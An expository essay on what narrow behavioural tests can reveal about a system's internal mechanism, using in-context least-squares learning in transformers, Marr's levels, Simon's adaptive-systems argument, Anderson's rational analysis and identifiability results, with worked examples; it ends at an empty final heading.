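# Inferring a system's internal mechanism from its behaviour on narrow tests: calculators, search and least squares

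## What it means to say that a system calculates, searches or fits a line

Researchers who study people, animals and machines often have to infer how a system works from what it does. They set it problems, compare its answers with those of a known method, and ask whether the system uses that method. A child who gets every sum right may add column by column or may remember the answers from practice. A rat that takes the short way to food may compare routes or may repeat a turn that led to food before. The inference is difficult for an adaptive system, one that learning, selection or design has shaped to do well in some range of situations, because such a system tends to give the answers its task requires, whatever procedure produces them. The difficulty grows when researchers rely on a narrow test, one whose inputs all share the structure that a particular method exploits.

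### A network that predicts as well as least squares

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict an output from examples. The network receives a list of inputs x, each with its output y, followed by a new x whose y it must predict. The same hidden rule connects x to y throughout a list, but the rule changes from one list to the next. In the experiment, each x consisted of 20 numbers and y was a weighted sum of them. If x were a single number, the rule would be a straight line through the origin, and the task would be to work out its slope.

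The standard method for such problems is least squares, which chooses the line or weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. Twenty examples are enough to determine 20 weights, so least squares makes no error with 20 examples. The network's error with 20 examples was 0.02, on a scale where answering zero every time scores about 1, and it fell to 0.0006 with 40. Simpler methods, such as averaging the outputs of the most similar examples, did far worse. Whether the network can be said to use least squares depends on what "use" means and on what a neural network is.

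A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Inputs pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from input to input, while the weights stay the same. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Programmers choose the network's layout and the training problems, but nobody writes down the procedure that results. Garg and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, in which "attention" layers combine information from different positions in the input.

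In-context learning means that a trained model uses examples in its input to answer a new query, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given the pairs "maison"/"house" and "chat"/"cat", followed by "chien", can answer "dog". In the regression experiment, training ends before the model receives a test list, so any fitting to that list has to happen in the activations.

Garg and colleagues calculated that the network could not simply be remembering rules from training. Training exposed it to about 32 million sets of weights, and picking the best match among them would still leave an error of around 0.2. They concluded that the network encodes an algorithm for learning linear functions. The calculation rules out one rival mechanism, meaning a different procedure that would give the same outputs on the inputs tested so far, but it does not show which of the remaining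 algorithms the network uses.

### One function, several algorithms

The vision scientist David Marr used a cash register to distinguish three levels of description in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, a chapter of his 1982 book.

The most abstract level concerns what the device computes and why. A cash register computes addition, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together, these conditions define addition. The next level, representation and algorithm, concerns how the device writes its numbers and what steps it uses to combine them. Most cash registers use ordinary digits, start from the right and carry. The lowest level is physical. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the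 register's transistors, and Marr mentions a working noughts-and-crosses machine built from wooden construction toys. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out that these are levels of analysis and do not divide a system into larger and smaller parts.

Marr stressed that the levels constrain each other only loosely, so that one function usually has several algorithms. Line fitting shows how this works. For a line through the origin, the least-squares slope is

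slope = Σxy / Σx²

where Σxy is the sum of each x times its y, and Σx² is the sum of the squared x values. Take the examples (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 7). The products add up to 28 and the squares to 14, so the slope is 2. For a new x of 4 the prediction is 8.

Gradient descent reaches the same slope without dividing. It starts from a guess w, often zero, and corrects it repeatedly:

new w = w + η(Σxy − wΣx²)

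Here η is a small fixed number, the step size. With η = 0.05 and the same three examples, the guesses run 1.4, 1.82, 1.946, 1.984. The bracket becomes zero exactly when w equals Σxy / Σx², so the guesses settle on 2. (Gradient descent is also the usual method for training networks. There it changes the weights. The proposal here is that a trained network might run something like it in its activations, on the examples in a single input.)

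Hagiwara (2026) explains in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* why the difference matters for transformers. Attention layers are good at multiplying inputs together, as gradient descent requires, but the direct formula needs a division that the network has to obtain in some other way. Most work on transformers and regression has therefore focused on gradient descent.

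The two algorithms also break down differently. Doubling every x and y in the three examples leaves the best slope at 2, and the formula still returns 2. Gradient descent with the old step size produces 5.6, then −4.48, then 13.66, moving further from 2 with each step. Marr observed more generally that algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and he used evidence of this kind to reject one of his own early proposals about human depth perception.

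### Calculators, search and least squares

The three mechanisms in question do not all belong to the same level, and this causes some of the confusion.

Here, a calculator is a component that takes operands and returns the exact result of an arithmetic operation, for any operands within its range. A store of remembered sums, however large, is not a calculator, and neither is a process that gives good estimates. A calculator can use any algorithm that meets the definition, such as column addition or repeated counting. Some AI systems send arithmetic to an external calculator program, but a log records those calls, so they don't have to be inferred from behaviour.

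A system searches when it generates several candidate actions or solutions, evaluates them and chooses among them based on the results. A chess program does this if it tries out possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best score. Saying that a system searches is therefore a claim about the steps it carries out. A navigation device that reads the shortest route from a finished table does not search when a driver asks for directions, even if its makers searched for months to fill the table. It may still give the same answers as a device that searches.

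Strictly, least squares names a function that assigns a line to each set of data, without specifying how to compute that line. "The network uses least squares" can therefore mean only that the network returns the least-squares prediction. A claim about a putative mechanism, the internal procedure that is supposed to produce the behaviour, must also specify the procedure, such as the direct formula or a certain number of gradient steps.

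### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that Garg and colleagues' network "does least squares" could be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is *output match*, which means that the system's answers agree with those of a named method on the tested inputs. Garg and colleagues define in-context learning itself in these terms, without specifying how the model arrives at its answers. A model learns a class of functions in context if its average error stays below some bound for lists drawn from a stated distribution.

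*Generality* is the claim that the agreement continues on inputs unlike those tested or trained on. A network that always took four gradient steps with a step size of 0.05 would agree with least squares to within one per cent on lists like the three examples above, but it would be very wrong on the doubled list. A test that contained only lists of the usual size could not reveal this. The real network stays accurate under moderate changes of scale in the new x and gets gradually worse under larger ones.

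*Process match* is the claim that the system's internal steps correspond to the steps of the named method. Generality does not establish it, even where agreement is perfect. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters give a simple example in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*. One procedure doubles x and then adds 2, while another adds 1 to x and then doubles the sum. Both procedures give the same output for every input, so no test of their outputs alone could distinguish them.

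Hagiwara's experiment comes closer to the opening case. Hagiwara trained ten small transformers to reproduce least-squares predictions from 50 noisy examples, with lines that need not pass through the origin. The direct formula then requires division by the variance of the x values. The networks contain an operation called layer normalisation, which divides activations by their own standard deviation. Hagiwara had shown on paper how a network could use this operation to carry out the formula. If a trained network did so, its divisor should follow the variance of the x values. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten networks. One of those two also had the lowest error, but the network with the next-lowest error had a correlation of 0.46.

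So networks with very similar outputs differed in the one internal sign that Hagiwara looked for. This does not prove that the other eight avoided division, because they may have spread it over several steps, and Hagiwara analysed only the most accurate network in detail. The comparison does show that error figures reveal little about how a network computes its answers. Four steps of gradient descent, with the best step size, gave an average error of 0.000061, against 0.000058 for the most accurate network. Hagiwara doubts that the network runs gradient descent because two layers are probably too few for enough steps, a reason based on the network's structure that could not have been found from its outputs.

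Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a causal account of when a system's internal steps correspond to an algorithm. They treat the algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another, and look for a translation from the system's internal states to the values of those variables. On their account, the system implements the algorithm if changing its internal states has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables. For the network to implement the slope formula, some part of its state would have to encode Σx². If an experimenter doubles the encoded value and leaves the rest of the state alone, the predicted slope should halve.

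Whether a system implements a particular algorithm depends heavily on which translations researchers allow. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues which shows that, under fairly weak conditions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if any translation is allowed, however contrived. A claim that a network's process matches an algorithm therefore means little unless its author limits the translations allowed. Much current work on neural networks allows only simple linear translations, though some researchers question that choice.

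*Reuse* is the claim that one internal component does the same job across different tasks. Even if further work confirmed the division step in Hagiwara's best network beyond doubt, that network has only one task, so nobody could infer that a larger model would use one such component both to fit lines and to convert currencies. Garg and colleagues trained a separate network for each family of rules they studied. One of these, trained on rules that were themselves small neural networks, could also predict linear functions, but good results on two tasks are compatible with two separate procedures. Saying that a model "contains a calculator" suggests that it has a general-purpose part, which a demonstration on one kind of sum does not show.

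### When an as-if description is enough

Often we don't need to know whether a system's internal process matches our description of it. An as-if description predicts behaviour without claiming that the described steps take place. In the best-known example, from *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he makes "lightning calculations from the formulas" of physics. Friedman did not think that players really do this. He was confident in the prediction because he thought that a player who could not reach much the same result in some way would not be an expert. Not every reader was satisfied with this argument. One, who quotes the passage in an essay on Evonomics, recalls being astonished on first reading it in 1967.

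Friedman's reasoning is sound for prediction under familiar conditions. Someone can use least squares to predict what Garg and colleagues' network will answer on lists like those it was trained on, and expect to be nearly right. Morrison and colleagues report that some philosophers regard the algorithms of cognitive science in general as useful fictions, comparable to the earth-centred model of the planets.

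Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers rarely need so little. They observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the system will do elsewhere, on tasks that are often vaguely defined. They may also want to know how it will change with further learning, which can depend on its hidden steps even when another system currently gives the same outputs. For example, a system that doubles x and then adds 2 needs one altered step to compute 4x + 2, but two to compute 4x + 4. A system that adds 1 and then doubles gives the same outputs as the first, but needs only one altered step to compute 4x + 4.

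## Why a well-adapted system reflects the structure of its test

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), gave a general explanation of why different mechanisms so often produce the same behaviour. He describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep ridge at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops briefly to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe, and a friend shown the unlabelled drawing might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope or of a boat tacking between islands. The ant cannot see far ahead and deals with each obstacle as it reaches it, so the irregularities in its path come from the beach. Another small creature with the same home might well follow a very similar path.

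Simon hypothesised that an ant, considered only as something that behaves, is quite simple, and that most of the complexity in its behaviour reflects its surroundings. He regarded this as an empirical claim, which one could test by building a machine of the ant's size, giving it a few rules for slopes and obstacles, and seeing how far its movements differ from the ant's. An ant's cells are very complicated, but Simon thought this might make little difference to its path.

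Simon then extended the hypothesis to human thinking, but he counted a person's memories as part of the environment the person adapts to. A child who gets every sum right may be adding column by column or remembering the answers. Which of these the child does depends largely on what the child has in memory, which Simon treated as outside the system.

### Inner and outer environments

Simon distinguishes a system's inner environment, which is its substance and organisation, from its outer environment, which is the surroundings in which it operates. If a system is well adapted, an observer can often predict its behaviour from its goals and its outer environment alone. Someone who knows that Arctic animals need to avoid being seen by their predators or prey can predict that many will be white, without knowing how their bodies produce fur. Economists predict how a firm will change its prices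 after a new sales tax without studying how its managers reach decisions.

Systems with very different insides can therefore achieve the same goal. Simon's example is a device that counts to a thousand. It could be a wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc, which has 1,080 positions, or a row of ten on-off switches, which has 1,024 settings. An observer who sees only the count cannot tell which device produced it.

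The inner environment "shows through", in Simon's phrase, when a system can meet the demands of its task only approximately. He describes an electric motor that has to reverse direction quickly. As long as the motor can reverse as fast as the task requires, an observer learns only what the task requires. If it can't, the delay reveals something about the electrical and mechanical laws that limit it. Similarly, a bridge is just a level surface to the traffic on it until someone overloads it. Even then, Simon says, the observer learns mainly about the parts of the structure that limit performance.

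A system's inner structure still matters. Miłkowski (2016) explains in *Models of Environment* that, in Simon's work, this structure is a constraint on adaptation that stays the same when the environment changes, so it helps to explain behaviour in every environment. This also suggests that if an error comes from a limit inside the system, we can check by looking for signs of the same limit in other tasks that should be affected by it.

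### The argument step by step

Simon was not writing about claims that a system uses a particular named method, but his reasoning applies to them directly:

- The system does well on the task.
- Each tested input has one best answer.
- Any mechanism that does well therefore gives that answer, or one close to it, on most of the tested inputs.
- The named method also does well, so the system's answers will agree with it whether or not the system uses it.

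Probability theory expresses the conclusion as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(match if named method) / P(match if rival)

Suppose a researcher puts the odds at 1 to 4 that a system uses the named method rather than one particular rival that also does well. The named method would give matching answers with probability 0.99, and the rival with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is then 1.04, so a match raises the probability of the named method from 20 per cent to just under 21 per cent.

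More tests of the same kind help only if the rival sometimes fails them. If its failures are independent, a hundred matches in a row give a likelihood ratio of about 62, which is substantial evidence. But if the rival gives the same answer as the named method on every input of the tested kind, the ratio is exactly 1, and even a million matches don't change the odds.

A match is still strong evidence against mechanisms that do badly, such as guessing. It shows that the system has some good way of doing the task, which may be all a user needs to know.

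### An averager that passes for least squares

The ratio is exactly 1 in a small case. A system receives the examples (1, 3) and (1, 5) and has to predict y for a new x. Least squares through the origin gives a slope of (3 + 5) / (1 + 1) = 4. A plain averager ignores x and returns the mean of the y values, which is also 4.

| New x | Least squares | Plain averager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |

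If every x is 1, including the new one, the two mechanisms agree on any set of y values, because the least-squares slope Σxy / Σx² reduces to the mean of the y values. A researcher could run thousands of trials with new y values, longer lists and more noise and never find a difference, since only varying x can distinguish the two mechanisms.

Changing the new x to 2 separates these two but doesn't rule out other rivals. One rival divides each y by its x and averages the results. For the two examples above, it also finds a slope of 4 and predicts 8. Distinguishing it from least squares requires examples with different x values. With (1, 3) and (2, 2), averaging the quotients gives a slope of 2, whereas least squares gives (3 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 1.4.

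The system's training data also matters. If every training example had x = 1, a plain averager would have been a perfect solution, and nothing in training would have favoured least squares. If the system was trained on many values of x and did well, its training record already rules out a plain averager, even if the researcher tests it only at x = 1.

### Why good predictors end up agreeing

The agreement in the example depends on a coincidence of the inputs, but there is a more general reason why good predictors agree. Suppose that a system sees some examples and a new x, and that its score is the squared difference between its prediction a and the true y. The examples usually leave several values of y possible. Averaging over these, weighted by their probability given the examples, we get

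average of (y − a)² = variance of y + (mean of y − a)²

The prediction a does not affect the variance, so the average error is smallest when a equals the mean of y given the examples, called the posterior mean. This holds for any task scored by squared error.

For line fitting, we can work out what the posterior mean is. Suppose that each problem has a slope w drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance t². Each y equals wx plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance s². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a slope given the examples is proportional to

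exp(−w² / 2t²) × exp(−Σ(y − wx)² / 2s²)

The left-hand factor reflects how common each slope is, and the right-hand factor how well it fits the examples. The combined exponent is a quadratic in w, so the result is again a bell curve, and its mean lies at its peak. At the peak the derivative of the exponent is zero:

Σx(y − wx) / s² − w / t² = 0

Solving for w gives

w = Σxy / (Σx² + s²/t²)

The noise averages out to zero, so the best prediction is this slope times the new x.

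This is the formula for ridge regression, a standard method that minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, which here is s²/t² times w². The same derivation works for several weights if they are independent and have the same variance. For the examples (1, 3) and (1, 5), the best slope is 8/3, or about 2.67, if the noise and the slopes have the same variance. If the variance of the slopes is ten times that of the noise, the best slope is 3.81, close to the least-squares value of 4. More examples also bring the two estimates closer, since Σx² grows while s²/t² stays the same.

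If the data has no noise and at least as many independent examples as weights, only one set of weights fits. The posterior mean is then the least-squares solution, whatever distribution the weights came from, provided that it allowed for them. Garg and colleagues' network met these conditions once it had 20 examples, so any predictor that did well with that many had to agree closely with least squares.

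The equation for the average error also shows that a system's error, averaged over the whole range of problems, exceeds the lowest possible error by the mean squared gap between its predictions and the posterior mean, which here is the ridge regression prediction. If the lowest possible error is 1.00 and a system's error is 1.01, its predictions differ from those of ridge regression by a root-mean-square average of 0.1. Two systems with that score can differ from each other by at most 0.2 on the same measure, even if they have nothing else in common.

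The derivation uses only the distribution of problems and the way answers are scored, with no assumptions about gradient steps, division or memory. With a different distribution, a different method would fit best. Suppose that slopes are always either 1 or −1, equally often, and that the noise has a variance of 4. The examples (1, 3) and (1, 5) then favour a slope of 1 by about 55 to 1. The best prediction at x = 1 is 0.96, far from the least-squares answer of 4, so a system adapted to these problems would not appear to use least squares.

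The guarantee is an average over the problems in the distribution, so it places almost no limit on what a system does with very rare inputs, and none on what it does with inputs that never occur. Two predictors with equally good scores may therefore give quite different answers on such inputs.

### Tasks with more than one good answer

The argument is weaker when several answers are equally good. In a city laid out as a grid, there are 20 shortest routes to a point three blocks east and three blocks north. Suppose a proposed search procedure always tries east first and therefore predicts one of these routes. If the system takes that route, the match favours the procedure by 20 to 1 over a rival that picks a shortest route at random. A second match on another problem of the same size would raise this to 400 to 1, if the rival makes a new random choice each time.

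The evidence is this strong only against a rival mechanism that doesn't favour any of the tied routes. A simple rule of going east whenever possible would produce the same routes without search. Agreement is more informative when there are ties, but we still need to ask which other mechanisms would break them the same way.

A system may also do reasonably well without reaching the best answer. Simon compares gradual adaptation to walking uphill until there is nowhere higher to step. In California, a walker who does this may stop at the top of Nob Hill in San Francisco, even though the state's highest point is Mount Whitney. He gives the example of a society that keeps its old system of measures because the costs of changing to metric come before the benefits. Where there are many such stopping points, the outcome depends on where the process started and which steps it took, so the system's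 behaviour partly reflects its history.

Simon disputed an argument from economics that he traces to Alchian and Friedman. According to that argument, competition eliminates every firm that does not act as if it were maximising profit, so it does not matter how firms actually decide. Simon replied that selection improves on what already exists, which does not show that the result is the best possible. The same is true of any learner, so researchers need to measure how close a system comes to the best answer before assuming that it gives that answer.

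### What errors and delays reveal

Errors are more informative than correct answers because, as Marr observed, algorithms tend to fail in different ways. The time taken can serve the same purpose when all the answers are correct. Simon discusses a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

The only solution is 526485 + 197485 = 723970, so a correct answer doesn't show how a person found it. There are 362,880 ways to assign the nine remaining digits to the nine remaining letters. Simon estimates that a person might need up to a minute to check each assignment, and several years of working time to check them all. People solve the puzzle, so they must use a more selective method. Simon describes one that starts from the right-hand column, where 5 + 5 makes T zero, and abandons a line of attempts as soon as a contradiction appears. This leaves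 68 branches to examine, which he thinks should take no more than ten minutes with pencil and paper.

Someone who solves the puzzle within ten minutes can't have checked every possibility by hand, but they may not have used Simon's method, since other selective methods may be just as fast. Simon also remarks that adding a subsystem with all the properties of a desk calculator to the brain would only slightly change the relevant assumptions about behaviour on this puzzle. The main difficulty is the number of possibilities, which faster addition does little to reduce. Solving an arithmetic puzzle is therefore poor evidence for or against a calculator inside the solver.

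Interpreting an error also requires knowing which task the system has adapted to. For example, if noise and slopes have equal variance, the ridge formula gives 2.67 as the best answer at x = 1 after the examples (1, 3) and (1, 5). A researcher who took least squares as the standard would record this answer as a large error and might look for a defect to explain it.

In *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* (1988), the psychologist John Anderson argued that his own field had made this kind of mistake. Researchers who propose a cognitive architecture, an overall design for the mind, often defend it with what he calls signature phenomena, findings that their design explains especially naturally. Anderson, who had developed such an architecture himself, concluded that we learn very little from these findings about the inside of the head and a great deal about the world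 in which people live.

One of Anderson's cases is the effect of practice. People get faster as they practise, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, following a power law. In an architecture called Soar, the explanation is chunking, the merging of several mental steps into one. Anderson instead asked how likely a memory is to be needed again, given how often and how recently it was used. Nobody could follow people around to record this, so he borrowed a statistical model of library loans, in which books differ in popularity and are borrowed less as they age. Applied to memory, and combined with a plausible link between need and speed, the model produces both the power law and a realistic forgetting curve. A well-designed retrieval system would therefore recall rarely used facts slowly, even though this looks like a defect.

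Another of Anderson's cases concerns his own architecture. People take longer to recognise a sentence they have learned, such as "The lawyer is in the park", if they have learned many other facts about the lawyer. Anderson had explained this "fan effect" by a fixed amount of mental activation that spreads from the concept "lawyer" and is shared among all the facts. But if there are n facts about the lawyer, each is relevant on average only 1/n of the time, so a system that prepares for the most likely facts would show the same delays. In an earlier experiment, Anderson had varied how often he tested each fact independently of the number of facts, and the delays depended on how likely a fact was to be tested.

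These results remove some apparent evidence for chunking and spreading activation, but they do not refute either. Anderson accepts that the mind may use both to achieve the adaptation he describes. His approach also assumes that behaviour is close to optimal, which he treats as a hypothesis to be tested because evolution does not optimise in many cases. Testing it is difficult because his procedure requires researchers to revise their assumptions about goals and environment when the predictions fail. With enough revisions, they could probably find, for almost any behaviour, a task for which it is the best response. The library model is more convincing because its assumptions about popularity and ageing come from records of real loans, and Anderson did not choose them to fit the memory data.

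### Whether learners prefer general methods

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the conclusion depends on the odds before the test. Someone who believes that a network uses least squares can argue that those odds were high. Learning is more likely to produce some of the mechanisms that fit the training data than others, and it may favour simple ones. Least squares is a single rule that covers every query, which is simpler than a collection of separate rules for different kinds of query.

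Whittington and Dorrell (2026) offer some support for this view in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* They point out that many kinds of neural network can approximate any function, so such networks could solve a task with any imaginable algorithm. Yet trained networks often resemble recordings from animal brains, which suggests that the two use similar algorithms. Whittington and Dorrell attribute this to built-in biases towards simple solutions, which they describe as poorly understood. In linear networks, for example, many different settings of the weights compute the same function, but if training also penalises large weights, the function determines how the network is arranged.

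Whittington and Dorrell add that their thesis is far from substantiated. Even if it is correct, it only partly supports the objection. What is simple for a network may not be simple for a mathematician, so a preference for simplicity doesn't automatically favour the textbook method. For example, they mention networks that learned to add numbers and take the remainder using waves of different frequencies, which is very different from classical models.

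A special-purpose shortcut can also be the simpler solution. If x is always 1, a plain averager needs only a sum and a count, while least squares also computes products and squares that don't change the result. A learner that favours simpler solutions would therefore be likely to learn the averager.

Whittington and Dorrell discuss an experiment by Jarvis and colleagues in which the more efficient solution depends on a detail of the task. A small network has to sort four points into two classes. The first two coordinates, x and y, form the XOR problem. They are equal in one class and different in the other, and no straight line in the x-y plane separates the classes. A third coordinate, z, also identifies the class, because it differs between the classes by a fixed amount. When that amount was large, the network learned to read the class from z, using two internal units. When it was small,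 the network solved the XOR problem, using four units, one for each point.

Both solutions sort the four points correctly, so testing a network on those points cannot show which one it has learned. A new point that combines the x and y of one class with the z of the other should distinguish them. Jarvis and colleagues explained the outcome as a race between two solutions learned at different speeds. Whittington and Dorrell show that a penalty on energy use leads to the same result, presumably because the network needs large weights to amplify a small difference in z. On their account, the same penalty produces different mechanisms when a single number in the task changes.

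The strength of the simplicity argument therefore depends on the training. If a system was trained only on x = 1, the argument gives no reason to expect least squares. It is stronger for a system trained on a wide range of inputs, because each simple shortcut would fail on some of them and a separate shortcut for every range would be hard to learn. The case for least squares then rests on the training record and on what is known about how hard different methods are for the system to learn. Researchers can assess both before they run the narrow test.

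## What can be learned in principle from outputs and from internal recordings

A test may fail to distinguish two mechanisms because its inputs are uninformative, as when every x was 1 in the comparison of least squares with the averager. Better inputs solve that problem. Other pairs of mechanisms give the same output for every input, so no test of outputs can distinguish them, and a researcher has to examine the system's internals or find some other kind of evidence.

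### Experiments on a sealed machine

The mathematician Edward Moore studied a simple form of the problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it to a new state, and each state has a fixed output. The experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but cannot open the machine.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine about which the experimenter knows nothing beforehand. For any experiment, some other machine would give the same outputs but behave differently in a longer experiment. For example, a lamp that has stayed dark for 98 presses of a single button may light up on the 99th. But if the experimenter knows that the machine has at most 100 states, 99 dark presses show that it will never light up, because by then it has either been in all 100 states or begun to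 repeat itself.

Such a limit makes identification possible, but it can still require too many tests to be practical. For example, a two-button lock that opens only after the right series of 20 presses needs just 21 states, but there are more than a million possible series to try.

Some differences between machines never show in their outputs, however long the experiment lasts. Suppose a lamp is on after an odd number of presses and off after an even number. The machine may have two states, or it may have four that it steps through in a cycle, lighting the lamp in the second and fourth. No sequence of presses can distinguish the two designs. Moore showed that if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, all machines indistinguishable from it share a single smallest version. Outputs can reveal this smallest version, but not whether the actual machine is larger.

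### Pictures, propositions and response times

Psychologists met a similar difficulty in the 1970s, when they disagreed about how the mind stores visual images. One side held that it stores them in a picture-like format. The other held that it stores them as propositions, which are abstract statements such as "the cup is to the left of the plate", and that it stores verbal information in the same format. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour could not settle the dispute.

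He started from the premise that nobody can test a claim about a format alone, because a format affects behaviour only through the processes that operate on it. Suppose each picture corresponds to exactly one set of propositions, and each set to exactly one picture. Then for any process that works on pictures, a propositional theory can include one that has the same effect on the corresponding propositions. In the worst case, this second process translates the propositions into a picture, applies the original process and translates the result back. The two theories therefore predict the same behaviour.

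In mental rotation experiments, for example, people take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same object when one is turned further from the other, which suggests that they rotate a picture in the mind. But a propositional theory predicts the same delays if the mind stores the object's orientation as a number and changes that number one degree at a time.

Anderson defended picture theories in the same way. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had objected that people can call up an image directly from a description such as "my living room", without searching through a pile of pictures. Anderson answered with a deliberately crude theory in which the mind stores a chess position as several overlapping grids of coloured dots, linked to strings of words such as "knight attacks king". The words lead directly to the right picture, so the theory can explain the finding without any propositions.

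Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that a psychological theory has to do more than produce the right responses. A theory that mimics another by translating between formats needs extra steps, which should take extra time. Its defenders would have to show that the delays occur, or explain why the translation adds no time.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One fallacy he listed was assuming that an invertible function connects the states of the two theories. If someone remembers only that the cup was to the left of the plate, many different pictures fit that proposition, so the original picture cannot be recovered from it. A picture theory and a propositional theory would then make different predictions about whether the person can recall the distance between the cup and the plate. Hayes-Roth also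 denied that propositional models deserve equal credit merely because they can account for data that support image models.

These replies rule out many rivals, but they do not remove the difficulty. A response time is another output, and a theorist can design a rival to match it, as the rotation example shows. Anderson accepted that parsimony and efficiency might show whether the mind has one code or two, but he thought only decisive physiological data could establish whether a code is pictorial.

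### How much evidence one trial can give

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on neural networks, turns the question of what an experiment can establish into a calculation. A mechanism, in the paper's sense, fixes the probability of every result of every possible experiment. A design specifies what the researcher can set and record. A certificate is a rule for deciding when to assert a claim about the mechanism. If the claim is false, the rule asserts it with probability at most α, whatever the actual mechanism is.

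The calculation depends on how far the true mechanism is from the nearest one that would make the claim false. For a true mechanism P and a rival Q, the distance is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

distance per trial = average of log(P(result) / Q(result)), for results produced by P

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. He and colleagues write D* for the distance to the nearest falsifying mechanism when the researcher divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way. They prove that a certificate which is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs

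average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D*

At α = 0.05, the evidence has to reach odds of about 20 to 1, which is about 3 nats (the natural logarithm of 20). If each trial contributes half a nat on average, that takes about six trials.

If D* is zero, some mechanism for which the claim is false gives the same results as the true mechanism, or results as close to them as we like. A certificate depends only on the results, so if its probability of asserting the claim is at most α when the claim is false, that probability is also at most α when the claim is true, however many trials we run.

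The bound applies directly to least squares and the averager. After the examples (1, 3) and (1, 5), least squares predicts 4x for a new x, and the averager always predicts 4. Suppose that the system's responses vary around its prediction with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 4. The distance between two such distributions is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance:

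distance = (4x − 4)² / (2 × 4²) = (x − 1)² / 2

| New x | Difference in prediction | Nats per trial | Least average number of trials at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 599 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1.5 |

Halving the difference between the predictions quadruples the number of trials.

Six trials at x = 2 can at best exclude the plain averager. The rival that divides each y by its x and averages the results predicts 8, as least squares does, so D* is still zero for the claim that the system uses least squares. Replacing the examples with (1, 3) and (2, 2) separates this rival from least squares by 0.045 nats per trial, because at x = 2 least squares then predicts 2.8 and the rival predicts 4. However, the plain averager now predicts 2.5, which is very close to least squares. The best way to exclude both rivals is to use the new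 examples in about 92 per cent of the trials and the old ones in the rest. D* is then about 0.041, and the researcher needs at least 72 trials on average. Considering further rivals cannot raise D*.

He and colleagues also describe a certificate for which the number of trials needed approaches the bound as α gets smaller. After each trial, the researcher takes the probability that a fixed mixture of mechanisms assigns to all the results so far and divides it by the probability that the best-fitting falsifying mechanism assigns to them. The researcher asserts the claim once this ratio reaches 1/α. Checking after every trial doesn't raise the error rate, and the researcher can adjust the division of trials as results come in, without knowing the best division in advance.

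### Two networks with identical outputs

To show that D* can be zero for networks with quite different structures, He and colleagues built two networks of four on-off units. In the first, each unit reads the other three and turns on if an odd number are on, with occasional errors. This network is recurrent, meaning its connections form loops. In the second, the units form a chain in which each copies the unit before it, also with errors. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output unit two steps later.

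In the first step of the recurrent network, units 2, 3 and 4 each combine the original state of unit 1 with those of two other units. In the second step, unit 1 combines the three results. The total then includes each of the other original states twice, which does not affect whether it is odd or even, and the original state of unit 1 three times, which has the same effect as including it once. The output is therefore a noisy copy of the input, as in the chain. With the error rates that He and colleagues chose, the output matches the input about 58 per cent of the time in both networks.

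The networks nevertheless differ in integrated information, which one theory identifies with consciousness. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has none. He and colleagues ask only whether an experiment could measure this quantity, not whether the theory is right. Setting the input and reading this output could not establish that the recurrent network has any integrated information, however many trials were run. Recording one interior unit instead gives odds of 20 to 1 that it does after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

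He and colleagues prove that, for any delay the experimenter chooses, every recurrent network has a loop-free counterpart with the same outputs at that delay. Each of these equivalences is specific to one delay or recording and can fail for another. These equivalences are therefore weaker than that of the two lamp machines, which give the same outputs in every experiment.

Recording some of a system's units doesn't guarantee that D* is above zero. In a similar network with five units, He and colleagues left two units unrecorded. Each hidden unit has a fidelity, which is 1 if the unit never makes an error and 0 if it is right only by chance. The recordings of the other three units depend on the hidden fidelities only through their product. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore give the same data as 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recordings are. The experimenter can distinguish the two pairs by setting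 one of the hidden units and observing the effect.

### Reading a value and replacing it

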